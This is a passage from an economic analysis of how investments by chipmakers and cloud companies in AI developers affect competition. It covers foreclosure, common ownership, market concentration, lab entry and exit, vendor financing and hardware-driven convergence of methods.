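Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom control none of the leading developers, so they could shut out rivals only through contracts, such as Nvidia's exclusive deal at the Ohio campus or a purchase commitment that uses up most of a developer's budget.

A chip shortage makes customer foreclosure harder, because developers buy whatever chips they can find and rival chipmakers can easily sell theirs. If chips became plentiful, a chipmaker that refused to supply a developer would lose a sale, so input foreclosure would be less attractive. But developers would still owe the amounts they had promised, in Anthropic's case well into the 2030s, and would have less money left for a new chip from another company. The commitments they signed during the shortage could therefore do more to shut out rival chips after it ends.

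### Which chips developers use

If stakes locked developers in, those that took Nvidia's money would buy few chips from anyone else.

| Developer | Chip designers that own shares in it | Chips it uses or has arranged to use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft | 5 GW of Nvidia capacity; 4.25 GW of Nvidia equipment in Ohio; 6 GW of AMD GPUs; 2 GW of Trainium; its own chip with Broadcom |
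| Anthropic | Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom | TPUs, Trainium, Nvidia GPUs, AMD hardware |
| xAI | Nvidia | Nvidia GPUs |
| Mistral | Nvidia | Nvidia chips |
| Thinking Machines | Nvidia, AMD | At least 1 GW of Nvidia systems |

Excluding OpenAI's own chip, Nvidia would supply roughly 54% of OpenAI's announced capacity (9.25 of 17.25 GW) if the Ohio campus comes on top of the 5 GW, or 38% (5 of 13 GW) if the 5 GW already includes Ohio. Both figures are below Nvidia's worldwide share of a little over 60%, even though Nvidia holds a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI's plans may change.

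Anthropic's spending is spread just as widely. Its contracts with Microsoft and SpaceX, which mainly give it Nvidia chips, are worth roughly as much as its lease of TPUs from Broadcom. However, either side can cancel the SpaceX contract at short notice. Anthropic has promised to spend still more on Google's and Amazon's clouds, where it can use those companies' own chips.

Nvidia's investments have clearly not stopped either company from using rival chips. Google and Amazon more plausibly won Anthropic as a customer by investing early, as Huang himself complained, but they did not lock it in, since it later signed contracts for Nvidia and AMD chips.

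The effect on smaller developers is harder to judge. SOMO cites a report that Mistral, in which Nvidia has invested three times, borrowed $830 million to buy more than 13,000 Nvidia chips. This could be lock-in, or Mistral may have wanted the best-supported chips. Thinking Machines has both Nvidia and AMD as shareholders but placed its large order with Nvidia, so shares alone can't explain its choice.

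AMD's sales also suggest that nobody has shut it out. Its data-centre revenue is far smaller than Nvidia's total revenue but has grown about as fast.

### More direct ways to weaken a rival chip

Nvidia can weaken competing chips without using its stakes in AI developers. The start-up Groq designed a chip for running trained models that was meant to use less power than a GPU. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and its president. SOMO reports that Nvidia recorded the deal at about $17 billion, although Groq's latest valuation was $6.9 billion. The licence was not exclusive, so Groq can still offer its technology to others, but it has to compete without those two leaders.

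Nvidia also owns shares in companies that its rivals depend on or compete with, including Synopsys, whose software chip designers use, and Intel, in which SOMO puts its stake at roughly 4%. Levy and colleagues consider a buyer's stake in its supplier more worrying than a supplier's stake in its buyer. A buyer that gains control of a supplier can make it refuse to sell to the buyer's competitors, and the supplier's other shareholders bear most of the lost sales. Control doesn't always require a majority. Levy and colleagues cite News Corp, which gained effective control of the satellite broadcaster DirecTV's parent company with 34%, and the British broadcaster BSkyB, which gained material influence over its competitor ITV with 17.9%. Nvidia's stake in Intel is well below both figures.

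AMD's agreements with OpenAI and Meta create stakes of the same kind, since each developer could come to own about a tenth of AMD, which supplies both. In principle, either could press AMD to supply the other last, but the other would resist. Their warrants also pay out in full only if AMD's share price reaches set targets, which is unlikely if AMD turns away large customers.

### One investor, several competing developers

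Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft all own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which could soften competition between the two even if every developer got the chips it ordered.

An investor with stakes in two competitors can lose money when one of them cuts its price. Suppose that two airlines each carry 100 passengers on a route at a fare of $200 and a cost of $150 per passenger, so each makes $5,000. The first cuts its fare to $190 and wins 40 of the other's passengers. Its profit rises to $5,600, while the other's falls to $3,000. A shareholder in only the first airline is better off, but one with 10% of each loses $140 and would have preferred no fare cut.

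In *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, Tecu (2021) lists the assumptions behind the theory. Competitors must earn more when they compete less, investors must care about the total value of their holdings, and managers must take their owners' wishes into account. Most of the dispute is about the last assumption.

Economists use Salop and O'Brien's framework to measure how much weight company j gives to the profits of its competitor k:

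λ(j,k) = Σ γ(i,j) β(i,k) / Σ γ(i,j) β(i,j).

Both sums run over all investors i. Here β is an investor's share of a company's profits and γ is its share of control, which researchers usually measure by votes. If no investor with votes in j owns any of k, λ is zero. If the only investors with much control of j own equal shares of both companies, λ is close to one, and j behaves almost as if the two had merged. The extra market concentration from common ownership is the sum of s(j) × s(k) × λ(j,k) over every ordered pair of competitors, where s is a market share. A route split equally between two airlines has an ordinary Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 5,000. If each airline gives the other's profits half the weight of its own, common ownership adds another 2,500.

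### The airline dispute

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, applied this measure to American air routes. The same large fund managers are often among the biggest shareholders in several airlines. They found that fares on a given route rose when common ownership did, and estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Passenger numbers fell as common ownership rose, so the higher fares did not simply reflect growing demand.

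Another test used a 2009 deal that had little to do with airlines, in which the fund manager BlackRock bought a competitor, Barclays Global Investors. Combining the two companies' portfolios increased common ownership on some routes more than on others, and fares rose more where common ownership increased more. The test implied that common ownership as a whole raised fares by 10% to 12%, although the BlackRock deal itself added only about half a percent.

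Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, objected that the measure of common ownership also depends on market shares, which may move with fares for other reasons. The measure's link to fares remained when they replaced the ownership data with placebo data, but vanished when they replaced the market shares instead. The link also weakened when they assumed that shareholders lose control of a bankrupt airline, and at least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied.

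In *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022) found a fault in the placebo test. If two airlines each had half of a route and one left, the test set the departed airline's share to zero but kept the other's at 50%. The shares no longer added up to 100%, so the placebo changed with the number of airlines on the route even when ownership had not. They built a version that tracked only changes in ownership among airlines that stayed, and it predicted higher fares more strongly than their original estimates had. On bankruptcy, Tecu replied that the effect grows when researchers leave out the bankrupt periods and disappears within them, as it should if shareholders' control is the cause.

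The corrected placebo and the BlackRock comparison make the original finding hard to dismiss, but it still depends on treating votes as the measure of control. O'Brien, who helped create the framework the airline researchers used, wrote in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019) that economists have not settled how ownership turns into control and that the empirical work is only loosely connected to the theory.

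### Does the theory fit AI developers?

Most of the chipmakers' shares in Anthropic carry no votes. In the airline measure, an investor without votes has a γ of zero, so Google, Amazon and Nvidia add nothing to the weight Anthropic gives its competitors' profits, however much of Anthropic they own. Dennis and colleagues tried other assumptions, such as influence through the threat of selling shares, and found no significant link to fares. Neither side of the airline dispute has therefore produced evidence that shares without votes soften competition. But chipmakers have forms of influence that fund managers lack, above all the supply of computing.

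Tecu points out that common owners may soften competition by doing nothing, if they replace owners who would have pushed managers to compete harder. That is plausible at an airline owned mainly by index funds, but less so at Anthropic, where the founders and employees have much of their wealth in the company.

Nvidia also has a strong reason to want developers to compete. Suppose it owned 3% of two developers, and softer competition raised their combined profit by $10 billion but cut their chip purchases by $5 billion. Nvidia would gain $300 million on its shares and lose about $3.7 billion in profit on chips, unless chips were so scarce that other customers bought them instead. Tecu cites a similar result for airlines by José Azar and Xavier Vives. Common ownership within the industry was associated with higher fares and common ownership across industries with lower ones, perhaps because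 some investors also owned companies that benefit from cheap flights.

The theory applies more directly to Google and Microsoft, because each owns part of a developer that competes with its own models. Even without votes, a stake can affect how they run their own businesses. If Gemini takes $1 billion of profit from Anthropic, Google loses about $134 million of it through its shares. Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI, would lose about twice as much by taking the same amount from OpenAI. That may still be too little to change how either company prices its models, particularly when the customers it gave up could go to a competitor in which it owns nothing.

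## Are there fewer independent frontier developers than there would otherwise be?

A chipmaker's investments can change the number of frontier developers even if it never refuses to sell anyone chips. The money may start companies that could not otherwise have afforded to train a large model, or it may help the richest developers get too far ahead for others to catch up. Telling which has happened requires counting the developers and estimating how many there would have been without the investments, and even the count is open to dispute.

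### Where the frontier begins

Most counts of frontier developers are based on how much computation went into training their models. Epoch AI searched company announcements, benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, for any trained with at least 10^25 operations. It listed 33 up to about the middle of 2025, made by twelve organisations. The number of organisations falls quickly with a higher cut-off.

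| Training operations | Developers with a model at that level |
|---|---|
| At least 10^25 | 12: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| At least 3 × 10^25 | 6: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| At least 10^26 | 2: Anthropic, xAI |

The last row is the least reliable. Epoch AI had no estimate for several of the newest OpenAI and Google models, and its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of model prices, uses 3.8 × 10^26 for the same model, which would add OpenAI to the row.

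Excluding Chinese developers removes three of the twelve (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai) and one of the six. DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese developer, is already missing from the list because its V3 model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train by Du's figures, a third of the lowest cut-off. A threshold based on computing power therefore misses the developers that found a way to use less of it, and those add most to technical variety.

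A fixed cut-off also becomes easier to pass every year. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. Based on past trends, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. All of that growth could come from companies that are already large.

Broader counts include many more models. Akimitsu, using another Epoch AI series, counts 30 frontier models in 2022, 121 in 2023, 168 in 2024 and 164 in 2025. The series has 23 for the first seven months of 2026, but the data for that period are too incomplete to show a fall. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 2025 models and American ones 68, so excluding China would remove almost half. This count uses "frontier" loosely, since 164 models cannot all be near the best of their year. One company may also release several models.

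### How evenly developers share the market

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared percentage shares, measures concentration better than a count does, because it gives little weight to tiny companies. Computing power makes a convenient example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers used in December 2025, in thousands of H100 equivalents: OpenAI 1,743, Google DeepMind 1,583, Anthropic 1,190, Meta 996, and xAI, by then part of SpaceX in Epoch AI's naming, 615. The total is 6,127, so the shares are 28.4%, 25.8%, 19.4%, 16.3% and 10.0%. The index is

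28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would have the same index, here about 4.5. The index for the whole industry is lower, because this calculation leaves out every smaller developer. American competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

The index also assumes that the five developers are fully separate. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, without voting rights. Treating them as one company would be wrong, but it gives an upper limit on how much that tie could matter. It would add twice the product of their shares, about 1,000, to the index and cut the number of equivalent developers from 4.5 to 3.1.

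Other measures give very different results. Akimitsu's index for the developers that release frontier models was about 490 in 2025. The index for usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, was 1,149 in July 2026, when the largest provider had a 19% share. Du's index for the market in running models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13%. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, but uses the old American threshold of 2,500 for high concentration.

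Spending is much more concentrated than usage. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual estimate by a venture fund that has invested in Anthropic, covers what businesses pay to call models from their own software. Anthropic had 55% of that spending in 2026, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, compared with 40%, 27% and 21% a year earlier. The sum of the three squared shares, a measure of concentration, rose from 2,770 to 4,067.

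| What is shared out | When | Index | Equivalent equal-sized developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released (Akimitsu) | 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Usage on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| The market in running models (Du) | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 5 |
| Computing power of five leading developers (Epoch AI) | December 2025 | About 2,200 | 4.5 |
| Business spending on model access (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | At least 4,067 | 2.5 at most |

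Price explains much of the difference between usage and spending. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, are cheap. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), they handled 78% of the text passing through its service in late November 2026, up from 31% a year before, yet closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can switch models easily, so its figures probably overstate how widely open models are used elsewhere.

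Chinese companies make most of the open models that American businesses pay for. Menlo Ventures puts their share at 89%, with 61% for Moonshot's Kimi alone, based on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). A count of independent developers that excludes China would therefore miss almost the whole open-weight part of the market. But open models accounted for only 4% of what businesses spent on model access, down from 6% a year earlier.

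Akimitsu contrasts this fragmented model layer with chips, where Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. That share alone would contribute 7,396 to a concentration index for chips. The contrast is real but depends on the choice of measures. Nvidia's share of the world's computing power is a little over 60% when Google's and Amazon's own chips are included, and that share would contribute only about 3,700. On that basis, business spending on models is about as concentrated as chips.

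Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, took a broader measure, using a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, such as news reports and press releases, dated from November 2022 to October 2026. The tenth of companies with the most relationships held 80% of them. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration rose even as more companies joined. Two of their three measures support this, but the third, the number of equal-sized actors that would give the same concentration index, also rose, which suggests the opposite. They weighted companies by the number of relationships mentioned, not the money involved, so a $30 billion stake can count for no more than a minor partnership. Heavy press coverage of OpenAI and Nvidia could also raise the measured concentration.

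The number of developers has grown since 2022 and usage has spread out among them, but business spending has shifted towards two companies in the last year. Chipmakers have invested in both of those companies and in many of the newcomers.

### Who came in and who left

When Nvidia (2026) reported its financial results in August, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a "golden age of new AI labs". He said that a year earlier a single lab had been driving the expansion. There are several new labs, and Nvidia has invested in most of the prominent ones.

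| Developer | What happened | Chip designers' part |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Started in 2024 | Venture funds supplied its first $1bn; Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026 |
| Reflection AI | Raised $2bn in October 2025 to build open-weight models | Nvidia supplied a reported $800m |
| Thinking Machines | Started in 2025 | Nvidia and AMD both invested; Nvidia did so twice |
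| Humans& | Started in 2025 | Nvidia and AMD held talks about investing; Nvidia joined its first round |
| Noeri | Launched in November 2026 with $110m | Nvidia invested alongside Menlo Ventures |
| Inflection | Lost its founders and most of its staff in March 2024 | Microsoft, an investor, hired them and paid for a licence; Nvidia had also invested |
| Adept | Lost its founders and part of its team in June 2024 | Amazon hired them and took a licence; Microsoft and Nvidia had invested |
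| Character.AI | Lost its founders in August 2024 | Google hired them and took a licence |
| xAI | SpaceX bought it in February 2026 | Nvidia had invested, but no chipmaker was the buyer |

The entrants differ greatly in how close they are to the frontier. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever runs, has no product, but it expects Nvidia's money to let it expand its computing tenfold within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Noeri, which Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin founded to work on AI that improves itself, is much further from the frontier (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). At the $25,000 per chip that Huang's figures imply, its entire $110 million would buy about 4,400 chips, which is enough for research but far too few to train a frontier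 model.

Fewer frontier developers exited than the table suggests. Of the three start-ups that lost their founders in 2024, only Inflection appears on Epoch AI's list of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Adept and Character.AI trained their own models at a smaller scale. SpaceX had no frontier model of its own when it bought xAI, so the number of developers did not change, although xAI can no longer decide anything without its new owner's consent.

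In each of the three 2024 cases, the absorbing company was a cloud company that designs chips and builds competing models. It hired the start-up's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the company outright, and the start-up stopped training frontier models. Nvidia had invested in two of the three start-ups, but its investments did not prevent this. The pattern fits the earlier distinction between the two kinds of chip designer. Nvidia gains from having more customers, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft can put a start-up's researchers to work on their own models.

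Reflection may blur that distinction. In early October 2026 it was reportedly about to release a powerful open-weight model meant to compete with both Chinese developers and the American leaders (Olson, 2026, *A powerful new model from startup Reflection*). A week later Nvidia was reportedly in early talks to buy the company, hire its staff or increase its stake (Riley, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*). Hiring the staff and taking the technology could avoid a lengthy review by competition authorities, according to the *Financial Times* (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*). Nvidia did something similar with the chip designer Groq. A purchase would remove an independent developer that Nvidia's own money had helped to create.

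### Would the newcomers exist without chipmakers' money?

No count can answer this, because nobody can observe the industry in which Nvidia, Google and Amazon kept their money. The useful quantity is how much of the chipmaker's money other investors would have supplied. Call the investment I and the replaceable fraction r. The investment then adds

I × (1 − r)

to the developer's budget. If r is one, the chipmaker has only taken another investor's place. If r is zero, the developer would have gone without.

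The case for supplier money is strongest for companies with small revenues and large plans. If nobody had replaced Nvidia's $800 million, Reflection would have raised $1.2 billion instead of $2 billion. It might have raised even less, since Nvidia's investment may have attracted others by suggesting that the company would get chips. Anthropic is the largest success supporters can cite. Google and Amazon invested from 2023, when Anthropic had little revenue and few investors were offering billions. Businesses now spend more with Anthropic than with any other developer. If Google's and Amazon's money was hard to replace then, the market has a third strong competitor partly because of it.

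A sceptic could accept all of this and still expect fewer developers in the end, because suppliers also fund the leaders, which raises what everyone else must spend. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Reflection's $2 billion round would cover about two weeks of OpenAI's planned spending.

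Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO*, sees the same bias in the size of Nvidia's investments. In September 2026 Nvidia joined a €3 billion funding round for Mistral, the largest a European technology company had ever raised. Three days later, news broke that Nvidia might invest $10 billion in Anthropic, more than the entire Mistral round. The comparison is slightly unfair because Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion, around 80 times Mistral's. Nvidia's $10 billion would buy under 1% of Anthropic, while the Mistral round was about a seventh of Mistral's value.

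Whether Nvidia's money widens or narrows the gap between leaders and newcomers depends on r for the leaders. Suppose that OpenAI spends $50 billion on computing in a year and Reflection spends $2 billion, that all of Nvidia's money is spent on computing that year, and that Reflection could not have replaced its share of that money.

| Could OpenAI have replaced Nvidia's $30bn? | OpenAI's budget relative to Reflection's, with Nvidia's money | Without it |
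|---|---|---|
| No | 25 times | 17 times ($20bn against $1.2bn) |
| Yes | 25 times | 42 times ($50bn against $1.2bn) |

In the first row Nvidia makes it harder for Reflection to keep up, even though it gives Reflection money. In the second it helps.

For the biggest developers, the second row now seems more accurate, at least for shares. Nvidia paid the public price for its Anthropic stake in November 2026, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion from other buyers, so Anthropic could very probably have sold those shares to others. In 2023 the first row would have been more plausible.

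Chipmakers' credit support, by contrast, is hard to replace. Lenders would finance only part of Anthropic's TPUs without Broadcom's support, and OpenAI needed Nvidia's guarantee for its Ohio campus because it lacks an investment-grade rating. The smaller labs have no comparable support. Osmonbekov reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts in November that the company would help finance selected customers' data centres only after looking closely at "the strength of what they have planned". That is sensible lending, but it favours developers that are already strong.

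The shortage of chips adds to the problem. Factories cannot increase accelerator output within a few months, whatever buyers pay, so a leading developer that receives extra money gets chips sooner and leaves fewer for the others. Over several years the effect may reverse. If the leaders' orders persuade TSMC and the memory makers to build more capacity, later entrants will find more chips for sale.

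### Developers that did without

Some developers provide a partial test of whether a frontier developer needs a chipmaker's money. Meta pays for its models from advertising profits, and Google also funds its own. DeepSeek built its best-known models with money from its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer. Safe Superintelligence raised its first billion dollars from venture funds, which contradicts the strong version of Huang's claim that such funds would not finance AI labs, but not his point about sums of $5 billion to $10 billion. Meta, Google and DeepSeek show that a frontier developer does not need a chipmaker's money if it has a rich parent company, but they give little reason to think a start-up without one could do the same.

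The largest comparison is with China, where American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips. Nvidia's August forecast included no revenue from Chinese data-centre computing, so it has little reason to fund Chinese developers, and American money is hard for them to get. Yet Chinese organisations released more frontier models than American ones in 2025. Du compares DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4.5 and finds that DeepSeek used about 115 times fewer operations and spent 63 times less on training ($5.4 million against $340 million), while the price per operation was about the same in both countries. Judging by these figures, scarcity pushed developers towards cheaper methods, a kind of diversity that a chip seller has no reason to fund.

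The comparison has several faults. DeepSeek's $5.4 million covers only the final training run and leaves out research, staff and failed attempts. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model, so the ratio is close to the largest available. The controls deprive Chinese companies of chips as well as investment, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Chip designers also invest in Chinese developers. Alibaba, which designs accelerators and builds the Qwen models, is a large investor in Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. The Chinese case therefore shows that many developers can exist without Nvidia's money, but not that they thrive without any strategic investor.

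Chinese developers also earn much less. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms take in about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in Epoch AI's tests of hacking ability, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A country with many developers that are each a little behind and short of revenue may have more variety, but those developers may be less likely to last.

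Deals that shrank offer a different test. Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI became a $30 billion share purchase. Cen and colleagues found 31 documents about the investment from February 2026 alone, which gave conflicting amounts. In one, Huang is quoted as saying that the larger sum was "never a commitment". OpenAI found other investors for most of its round and still planned to triple its spending on computing that year, which suggests that r was high for OpenAI. The test is weak, because Nvidia would have paid the $100 billion in stages as each gigawatt of chips came into use, and little of it would have arrived in 2026 anyway.

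A small developer that lost an expected investment would provide much better evidence about r than anything that happens to OpenAI. Poolside could be such a case if Nvidia never made the $1 billion investment that it was reported in 2025 to be planning. The evidence would be Poolside's later funding and whether it kept training general-purpose models or narrowed its ambitions.

The evidence suggests that chipmakers have increased the number of labs trying to reach the frontier. The evidence that they have increased the number that stay there is much weaker, because no lab founded after 2023, with or without chipmakers' money, has yet taken a large share of business spending.

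### If spending falls

The extra developers may also be the ones most likely to disappear in a downturn, because their funding comes largely from Nvidia, which depends on the same boom. Osmonbekov reports that the analyst James Kisner called Nvidia "double exposed", through its chip sales and its shareholdings. Its guarantees expose it in a third way, since lenders would call on them when OpenAI was in trouble.

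Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion amounts to about $463 billion a year. In a rough scenario where sales fell by a third for a year at a 75% gross margin, Nvidia would lose about $116 billion of gross profit. If its $110 billion of shareholdings also halved in value, it would lose another $55 billion. The Ohio guarantee, capped at $105 billion, would not matter at first because it only begins to take effect in 2028.

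Nvidia would survive this easily. It would still earn about $230 billion in gross profit, against operating expenses of less than $40 billion at its current rate. It generated almost $70 billion of free cash in the first half of its financial year. But its long-term debt rose from $7.5 billion to $32.4 billion over the same months, and its shareholders would press it to stop buying shares in companies that were losing value. Corporate investors have usually retreated in downturns.

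Small developers would feel that retreat first. Nvidia has backed all five newcomers in the table above, so one decision by the company could affect each one's next funding round. If labs had different investors, some would still fail in a downturn, but probably not all at once. However, a chipmaker, unlike a venture fund, loses sales when a customer closes, so it may keep a struggling lab alive for longer. That incentive is weak when the lab buys few chips, and a chipmaker that is cutting its investments might prefer to save OpenAI.

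Spending had not fallen by late 2026, but it seemed to be growing more slowly. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that American businesses' AI spending, tracked through payments on the finance platform Ramp, rose only 1.65% in October. After early October, OpenRouter's customers increased their use of models much faster than their spending. Menlo Ventures estimated that business spending on AI grew more than fivefold in a year, but its estimate is worldwide and covers the months before then.

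Some of Nvidia's recent plans would share the financial risk with outside investors. In August it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and three other financial firms to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Developers would then rely less on Nvidia's own balance sheet, but their funding would depend more on lenders' willingness to finance AI.

The nearest precedent is the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. New American phone and internet companies needed equipment before they had customers, and manufacturers lent them the money to buy it. By 2000 Lucent, the largest American maker of telecoms equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual sales of $34 billion. Nvidia's guarantees come to at most $118 billion, which is also about a quarter of its annual sales at the latest quarterly rate.

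Lucent's customers included Winstar, a start-up that connected office buildings by radio. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion, mainly to build its network. When capital became scarce, Winstar could not raise more, and in April 2001 Lucent refused it a further loan. Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks. Several internet providers that had competed with the established phone companies, including NorthPoint, Rhythms and Covad, also went bankrupt that year. Lucent's customers stopped ordering, it wrote off what they owed, and by 2003 its annual sales had fallen to about $8.5 billion.

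Vendor financing thus raised the number of telecoms companies for a few years but did not keep them in business. Most of the survivors had established customers, and the old phone companies bought the largest remaining long-distance carriers in the middle of the decade.

Lucent had thin margins and was consuming cash, while Nvidia has a gross margin of about 75%. Much of the fibre laid in the 1990s went unused, whereas AI developers are short of chips. However, almost 90% of Nvidia's guarantees support a single customer, and chips lose value much faster than fibre, so a surplus of older accelerators would be worth something for only a few years.

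The telecoms collapse also made capacity cheap. In December 2001 another phone company, IDT, bought Winstar's business for about $42.5 million, a small fraction of what Winstar had borrowed. A fall in AI spending could leave a similar surplus of computing capacity, and a new developer could then train a model for much less than today. But the most likely buyers of that surplus would be companies that still had cash, and the largest of those are Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

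## Do developers with the same investors build more similar systems?

Chipmakers have helped increase the number of labs trying to reach the frontier, but the new labs could all use the same method. Almost every leading language model is a Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. If a chipmaker's money makes developers less likely to try other designs, the industry could end up with more companies but less varied methods.

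### How a chip can favour a method

A research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this effect its name. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to matrix multiplication, and deep networks became practical only after researchers began using GPUs, which were designed for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

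An accelerator does some operations much faster than others, and engineers write software that speeds those operations up further. Methods that use those operations then run faster, so more researchers adopt them, and chipmakers design the next chip with those methods in mind. Hooker noted that a new chip took two to three years to develop, cost $30 million to $80 million, and made economic sense only if people used it for more than three years. Designers therefore aimed at models that already had commercial uses.

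Suppose a new method needs a fifth as many operations as a Transformer, but a developer's chips perform them only a tenth as fast as the Transformer's. The method would cost twice as much to run, so the developer would probably drop it. It might cost a fifth as much as the Transformer on a chip designed for it, but chipmakers won't design one for a method that developers have dropped.

Hooker's more recent example was the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to better recognize rotated objects. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Collapse or Preserve* (2026) describes a similar problem with spiking networks, whose units are inactive most of the time, so that about 90% of the multiplications involve a zero. Skipping those multiplications should make the network up to ten times faster. On an Apple GPU, however, picking out the non-zero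 entries took longer than doing every multiplication, because the chip reads memory best in regular blocks. Hand-written code for the task was more than 100 times slower than the manufacturer's standard matrix routines.

Neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, handle spiking networks well, but the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that they cannot yet run frontier-scale language models. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that specialised chips might also hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

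Nobody knows whether any of these methods would have beaten the Transformer. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), an essay on the Transformer's dominance, argues that the design spread partly because it relies on the large, regular matrix operations that GPUs do best, but does not claim that the alternatives were better. Hooker also acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Concentrating on one method also has benefits, since everyone's improvements to software and chips help everyone else.

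Chips push developers toward similar methods regardless of who owns shares in the developers, and changing supplier does little to prevent this. According to *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (2026), GPUs from four manufacturers have grown more alike over 15 years. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are also designed around matrix multiplication. Anthropic's use of three chip families is therefore good evidence that it does not depend on one supplier, but weak evidence that it works on unusual methods.

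An investor adds to the hardware lottery only if its money changes what a developer would otherwise have tried. That seems unlikely for a company that already planned to train large Transformers. It is more plausible for a young lab that has not yet settled on a method, the stage at which Wang found that corporate money reduced disruptive patents.

### Technical partnerships

When Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic in November 2025, the two companies also announced plans to work together to make Anthropic's models run more efficiently on Nvidia's chips and to adapt Nvidia's future chips to Anthropic's work. Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic for its Trainium chips.

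Joint engineering could make developers more alike, because Nvidia sells the resulting chips to other developers too. A smaller lab that buys them gets hardware designed partly for Claude, and methods close to Anthropic's will run best on it. But Anthropic could also use the partnership to get support for a new method, which would be harder for a small lab with an equally unusual idea.

The Nemotron Coalition gives developers a more direct reason to build similar systems. Nvidia launched it in March with eight companies: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia owns part of at least three of them (Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines). Mistral and Nvidia agreed to develop a base model, which is trained on a large body of text but not yet trained to behave as an assistant. The other members would contribute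 data, tests and expertise to its later training. Nvidia would host the work on its cloud service and release the result openly as the foundation of its Nemotron 4 models.

A shared base model could save a small lab most of the cost of training, leaving it more to spend on unusual research. But every lab that builds on it also takes on the same training data and errors. Labs can share a base model without an investment. For example, Nvidia's small Nemotron 3.5 Bolt model, released in October (NVIDIA, 2026), is built on Google's Gemma 4.

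So far the coalition has not replaced its members' own work. Mistral released its own Large 4 model in October (merve, 2026, *Welcome Le Chonk*, Hugging Face blog). It is too early to say whether members' systems will become more alike, because the first Nemotron 4 model is not due until early 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models*).

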